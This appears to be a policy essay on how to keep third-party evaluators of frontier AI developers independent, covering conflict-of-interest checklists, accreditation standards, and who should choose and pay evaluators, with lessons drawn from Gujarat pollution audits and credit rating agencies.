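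An evaluator shows it has met the standard by filling in a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, lists three early examples of adoption: a Transluce evaluation on mental health, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio's principles. All three come from evaluators, so outsiders may not have confirmed that the checklists are correct.

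In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticized the group's independence, looks for loopholes in the standard. He points out that one question on the checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period; *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

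METR, for example, answered no for its November assessment of Anthropic, although a team member had discussed a job there during the work. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered OpenAI, and a METR researcher who worked on it had recently left that company. The report's checklist did not mention the researcher's previous job.

The first case is less damaging than it looks, because METR disclosed the job talks anyway. AEF-1's general rule calls for disclosure of potential conflicts but leaves evaluators to decide what counts as one, and the second case suggests that they will sometimes be lenient. A question about the previous two or four years would be easy to add and would not exclude anybody, which matters in a field this small.

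Bak-Coleman also notes that the rule on control mentions only the developer under evaluation. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a rival's investment is a kind of conflict that medical bodies take seriously. The two main American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing drug company discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. This is close to the Media Rating Council's rule on vested interests.

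The September letter goes further than AEF-1. AI Evaluator Forum wrote that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff. It also wrote that redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' data, and that developers should not retaliate over unwelcome findings. More than 100 people had signed the letter when it came out, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 200. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind any organization.

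Anthropic's October terms for METR met several of these conditions. The letter may not be the reason, because developers had called for embedded evaluators before it appeared. Outsiders can still compare the next contract with the letter.

### The developers' version

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published a report that sorts third-party assessments into three kinds (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Assessors can confirm the developer's tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They can also provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology.

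These distinctions are useful because a press release may describe all three as "third-party testing". A biologist who helps a developer write its own test, for example, has not checked the developer's conclusions.

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes what members do or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards", so developers have nothing to adopt or break, and nobody checks compliance. Developers choose when to involve an outsider and how deeply. The report lists independence of judgement as a feature of good assessments but sets no rules on shares, fees or former employees. It also says that a company's own staff can take part in open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* says internal auditors are not independent enough to provide credible assurance, which is surely right when the assurance is meant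 for people outside the company.

The two groups also disagree about access. The developers' report recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. Evaluators want to see what senior staff see. The developers' concern about theft is fair, since each additional person with access increases the risk that secrets get out. But the developer decides what is necessary, and evaluators can't request documents they don't know exist. The report also doesn't require publication, although it says that good assessments are open about their limits.

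By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further by promising employee-like access. The report also calls for an accreditation framework to identify qualified assessors, so developers are not opposed to the idea in principle, but it doesn't specify who should run the framework.

### ISO/IEC 42006

The international standards bodies have taken a more conventional approach. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organization should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. Companies can hire a certifier to confirm that they meet it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers. Committees of experts from national standards bodies wrote both standards, and many such experts work for companies that sell or use AI.

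The newer standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and adds requirements on knowledge of AI and audit planning. A certifier may not certify a management system it helped design. The client pays for the audit and must give the certifier access to its records and staff. Outsiders can find out whether a certificate is valid, but the audit report normally goes only to the client.

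Accreditors such as ANAB and UKAS can accredit the organizations that certify developers to ISO/IEC 42001, an established outside check that the other schemes lack. Developers already use the system, including Anthropic, which obtained its certificate in January 2025, before the rules for AI certifiers were final.

But the certificate covers only how a company manages AI, and issuing one doesn't require testing a model's dangerous capabilities. The standard would be most useful for the parts of an audit that resemble ordinary inspection, such as checking whether a developer follows its own procedure before a release.

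### A small circle

The best argument for starting with private standards is that they already exist. METR used AEF-1 in a published report less than six months after the standard came out, while California has until January 2028 just to publish its criteria for designating evaluators. AEF-1 was also written by people who know where evaluations go wrong because they run them. And even a weak disclosure rule is better than none, since much of the evidence against AEF-1 comes from what evaluators and their staff published about themselves.

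The main objection is that the same people hold positions in several of the organizations involved. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced links between AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum's members, and found that staff move freely among all three. The head of one member, Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and later ran the AI programme of Longview, a charity that funds work on AI safety. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and once advised Transluce. Dattani also co-founded a company that works on insurance for AI, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the September letter. None of these jobs is improper, but evaluators, insurers and overseers who are supposed to check one another do so less well when they share directors and advisers.

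Evaluators may also receive money from developers' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves, had carried out no paid evaluations, and does not let funders control what it publishes. Even so, a report that badly hurt Anthropic could make some of Transluce's largest donors poorer. METR, another leading evaluator, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. AEF-1 evidently allows both policies.

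Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for environmental inspectors. The comparison raises a fair question about trust, but it doesn't show that the findings are biased. METR criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which an evaluator that was merely protecting its friends would be unlikely to do.

A close circle may do more harm through what it overlooks, because people who share training, funders and worries are likely to test for the same dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September 2026 that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so the group contains some disagreement.

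Neither the AI Evaluator Forum nor the Frontier Model Forum gives control to the people who rely on evaluation results, such as insurers, business customers or public agencies. In the AI Evaluator Forum, evaluators write the rules for evaluators, much as if Nielsen and Arbitron had written the Media Rating Council's Minimum Standards. In the Frontier Model Forum, the companies under examination describe how outsiders should examine them. At the Media Rating Council, by contrast, ratings services can't be members, and their customers decide whether to accredit them. A congressional committee was also watching the Council's founders, while the accountants' system of mutual review went years without an effective outside check before it collapsed.

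AEF-1 is still worth keeping. A quick revision could close its gap on recent employment, and another body could check the completed checklists against contracts, payrolls and shareholdings. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in an assessment after learning all the details. This is a good test, but METR currently decides for itself whether it passes.

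## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

A conflict-of-interest policy like METR's does not change who hires the evaluator. In most industries a company picks its own auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. Researchers in India have tested what happens when someone else makes those decisions, although the auditors they studied measured smoke and waste water from factories.

### The experiment in Gujarat

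In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly outside audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system, which already had many of the safeguards an AI accreditor might adopt. The state's pollution board certified the auditors, recertified them every two years and could strike them off for false reports. No audit firm could examine the same plant more than three years in a row.

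But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For a random half of them, the researchers and the board made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
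- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

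The researchers also sent the colleges to check some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report this falsely, which brings the rate down to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

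Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, gives the cut as 28%. Most of the cut was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. An honest AI evaluation would likewise do little to change a developer's behaviour if no one acted on it.

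Because the researchers made the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but the bonus had no randomized control group, so this is only a comparison over time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who faced no back-checks could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and if clients chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business.

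The board later adopted only part of the package. Random assignment and fixed fees began across Gujarat in January 2015, but the board had not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the study. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may have held the board back. The experiment never tested random assignment and fixed fees without back-checks, so it provides little evidence of how well Gujarat's present system works.

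### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Their market is closer to AI evaluation, and its history is a warning. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the 1970s photocopiers made it easy to share them without paying, so the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds, as Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* explains. AI evaluators also have difficulty charging readers, because anyone can read a published evaluation for free.

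An issuer that disliked a rating could now go to another agency. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave top ratings to many complex mortgage-backed securities that later defaulted. Brookings notes that ordinary corporate bonds did not have this problem. Thousands of companies issue those bonds, so an agency could risk offending one of them. Only a few banks issued most of the complex securities, so losing one would have badly hurt an agency's business. An evaluator that lived on fees from frontier developers would also depend on a small number of clients, perhaps five, and would sell a product that outsiders find hard to check.

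Some of the evidence comes from the agencies' own emails. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the US Senate, Franken (2013) quoted an official at Standard & Poor's (S&P) who wanted to discuss changing the rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Besides conflicts of interest, the agencies' models contributed to the bad ratings because they contained little or no data from a period of falling house prices.

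In 2010 Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed that a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rather than the issuer, choose the rating agency that gives each complex security its first rating. The board would have considered each agency's capacity and expertise, and eventually its track record. Investors, such as pension fund managers, would have held most of the seats, alongside rating agencies, banks and academics. The Senate approved the amendment 64 to 35, according to HousingWire.

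About a month later, House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study, as Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, had suggested. Barr (2010), in *Moody's, S&P get a study break*, reported that shares in Moody's and in S&P's owner rose 5% on the news. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Barr that the plan for a board had obvious flaws and that Frank evidently thought it was a stupid idea but didn't want to say so.

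Opponents had reasonable concerns. An S&P representative later argued that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. The law, in the US Code (2020), required the SEC to examine how to measure a rating's accuracy and whether assignment would create moral hazard, which might happen if investors assumed that the government stood behind the ratings.

The SEC's study, published in December 2012, listed the pros and cons of several plans without choosing one. The SEC held a public discussion in May 2013 but had taken no further action about three years later, so nobody found out whether assignment would have worked. Brookings reads the law as requiring the board if the SEC recommended nothing else, while Franken said the law left the SEC to decide how to act. A legislature that wants an accreditor to assign AI evaluators should write that duty into the law with a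 deadline, because the companies that benefit from choosing will still be lobbying when a study ends.

### Four ways to pay for AI evaluation

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What a developer can do after a harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hiring | Developer | Developer | Hire someone else next time |
| Assignment | Accreditor | Developer, at a fixed rate | Ask the accreditor for a different evaluator |
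| Pooled fund | Developer or accreditor | All large developers, through a levy | Hire someone else, unless the accreditor assigns |
| Public funding | Government | Taxpayers | Lobby to change the evaluator's budget or leadership |

#### The developer pays and chooses

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among licensed evaluators. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would let developers hire their own auditors without a government licence, according to Fathom's newsletter *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* from the same month. Fathom calls this the weakest of the plans it compares, but it is not neutral, having promoted licensed evaluators for two years.

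Developers who hire their own evaluators can move quickly and return to a team that already knows their systems and has kept their secrets. But they can also shop for a lenient evaluator, and rules on fees, such as SB 813's ban on pay that depends on the findings, don't prevent this. Suppose an evaluator charges a flat $1 million for a yearly assessment. If a mild report gives it a 90% chance of winning next year's contract and a harsh report gives it a 50% chance, the harsh report costs it $400,000 in expected income, even though its fee doesn't depend on the findings.

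A shortage of evaluators could make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one. If only one team can test for biological risks and the law requires the test, the developer has to accept that team. But where evaluation is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the only qualified team can skip the evaluation. Duflo and colleagues say that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight.

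#### The developer pays and an accreditor assigns

The Media Rating Council does something similar: a ratings service pays for its audit, but the Council hires the auditor. The Council can draw on large accounting firms, however, while an AI accreditor might have only three evaluators qualified to test for biological risks. If one employs someone who has just left the developer and another is fully booked, only one is left. Random assignment would work better for cyber tests, where more teams are likely to qualify.

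Assignment also increases the number of people who know a developer's secrets. If five teams of ten people each took a one-year turn, fifty outsiders would have seen the company's systems after five years. With three-year terms, only twenty would have. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an evaluator of a frontier developer does. Long terms give evaluators more time to become friendly with the staff they assess, but a fixed end date means they can't win an extension by being lenient.

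A developer should be able to object to an assigned team because of poor security or a conflict of interest, as long as the accreditor decides whether the objection is valid. Otherwise the developer could reject one team after another until it got the one it wanted.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes repeat audits, which the accreditor could use instead of back-checks, perhaps for one evaluation in five. Bonuses for accuracy could work for some cyber tests, but not for alignment evaluations, which have no answer key.

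#### A levy or pooled fund

Anthropic has backed pooled funding more clearly than any other developer. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) also suggests cooling-off periods before evaluators take other jobs, and warns that companies may seek out "whichever evaluator(s) will ask the least of them". To counter this, it suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

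Anthropic would give up some control under this plan, so the proposal is less self-serving than most developers' advice on evaluation. But it lists pooled funding and random assignment only as possibilities, and a government could make the mistake of adopting one without the other. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant that chooses its own auditor can shop for a favourable one even if a central pool pays.

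The levy would be a small expense for developers. The 23 full-time evaluators needed to examine four questions at five developers twice a year would cost about $11.5 million, assuming $500,000 each for pay, equipment and overheads. Anthropic's framework would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If five companies each spent that minimum, the levy would be about 0.2% of their spending. It would be just over 1% even if continuous monitoring, new tests and repeat evaluations made the work five times as expensive.

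The levy should be compulsory, like the fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees accounting firms in the United States. If it were voluntary, developers could threaten to stop paying after a run of bad reports. METR, which accepts no money from AI companies, would have to decide whether it could accept money that a government had collected from them.

A fund's main advantage is that it could pay to train new evaluators before any developer needs them. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized OpenAI's blueprint for relying on an ecosystem of certified assessors that doesn't exist yet, and for reducing several years of work to single sentences. Anthropic acknowledges the same shortage and proposes funding new organizations that want to become evaluators. Its proposal would also require evaluators to protect any sensitive access they receive, which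 a small nonprofit may struggle to afford. A fund could build one secure facility for several evaluators to share, although a break-in there might expose several developers at once.

#### Public funding

A government can pay private evaluators through grants or contracts, or it can do the testing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many products or firms to check and the possible harm was smaller, as with radio devices.

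Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings or involve national security. Private firms, overseen by a public body, could audit a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access. This division makes sense for security, because government staff can hold clearances and work with classified information about weapons. But the comparison shows how governments usually divide the job. It doesn't measure how well the nine regimes work, and governments may have divided some of the job badly.

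Stein and colleagues' staffing estimate is also much larger than 23. They think a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They call this a rough first approximation, based partly on the size of agencies in other industries and adjusted to an American generative-AI market worth $25 billion in 2024. Their figure covers a much broader job, including overseeing private auditors. They suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies for busy periods, which would help only if those experts weren't already working for developers or private evaluators.

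Public funding frees evaluators from relying on developers' fees but leaves them dependent on politicians, who may cut their budget after an embarrassing report. A compulsory levy that went straight to the public evaluator would reduce that risk. The accreditor could use the same levy to pay private teams, and could choose the team for each test wherever at least two or three were qualified. Where only one team could do a test, as may be the case for biological weapons tests for some time, the government's own evaluators could repeat part of its work.
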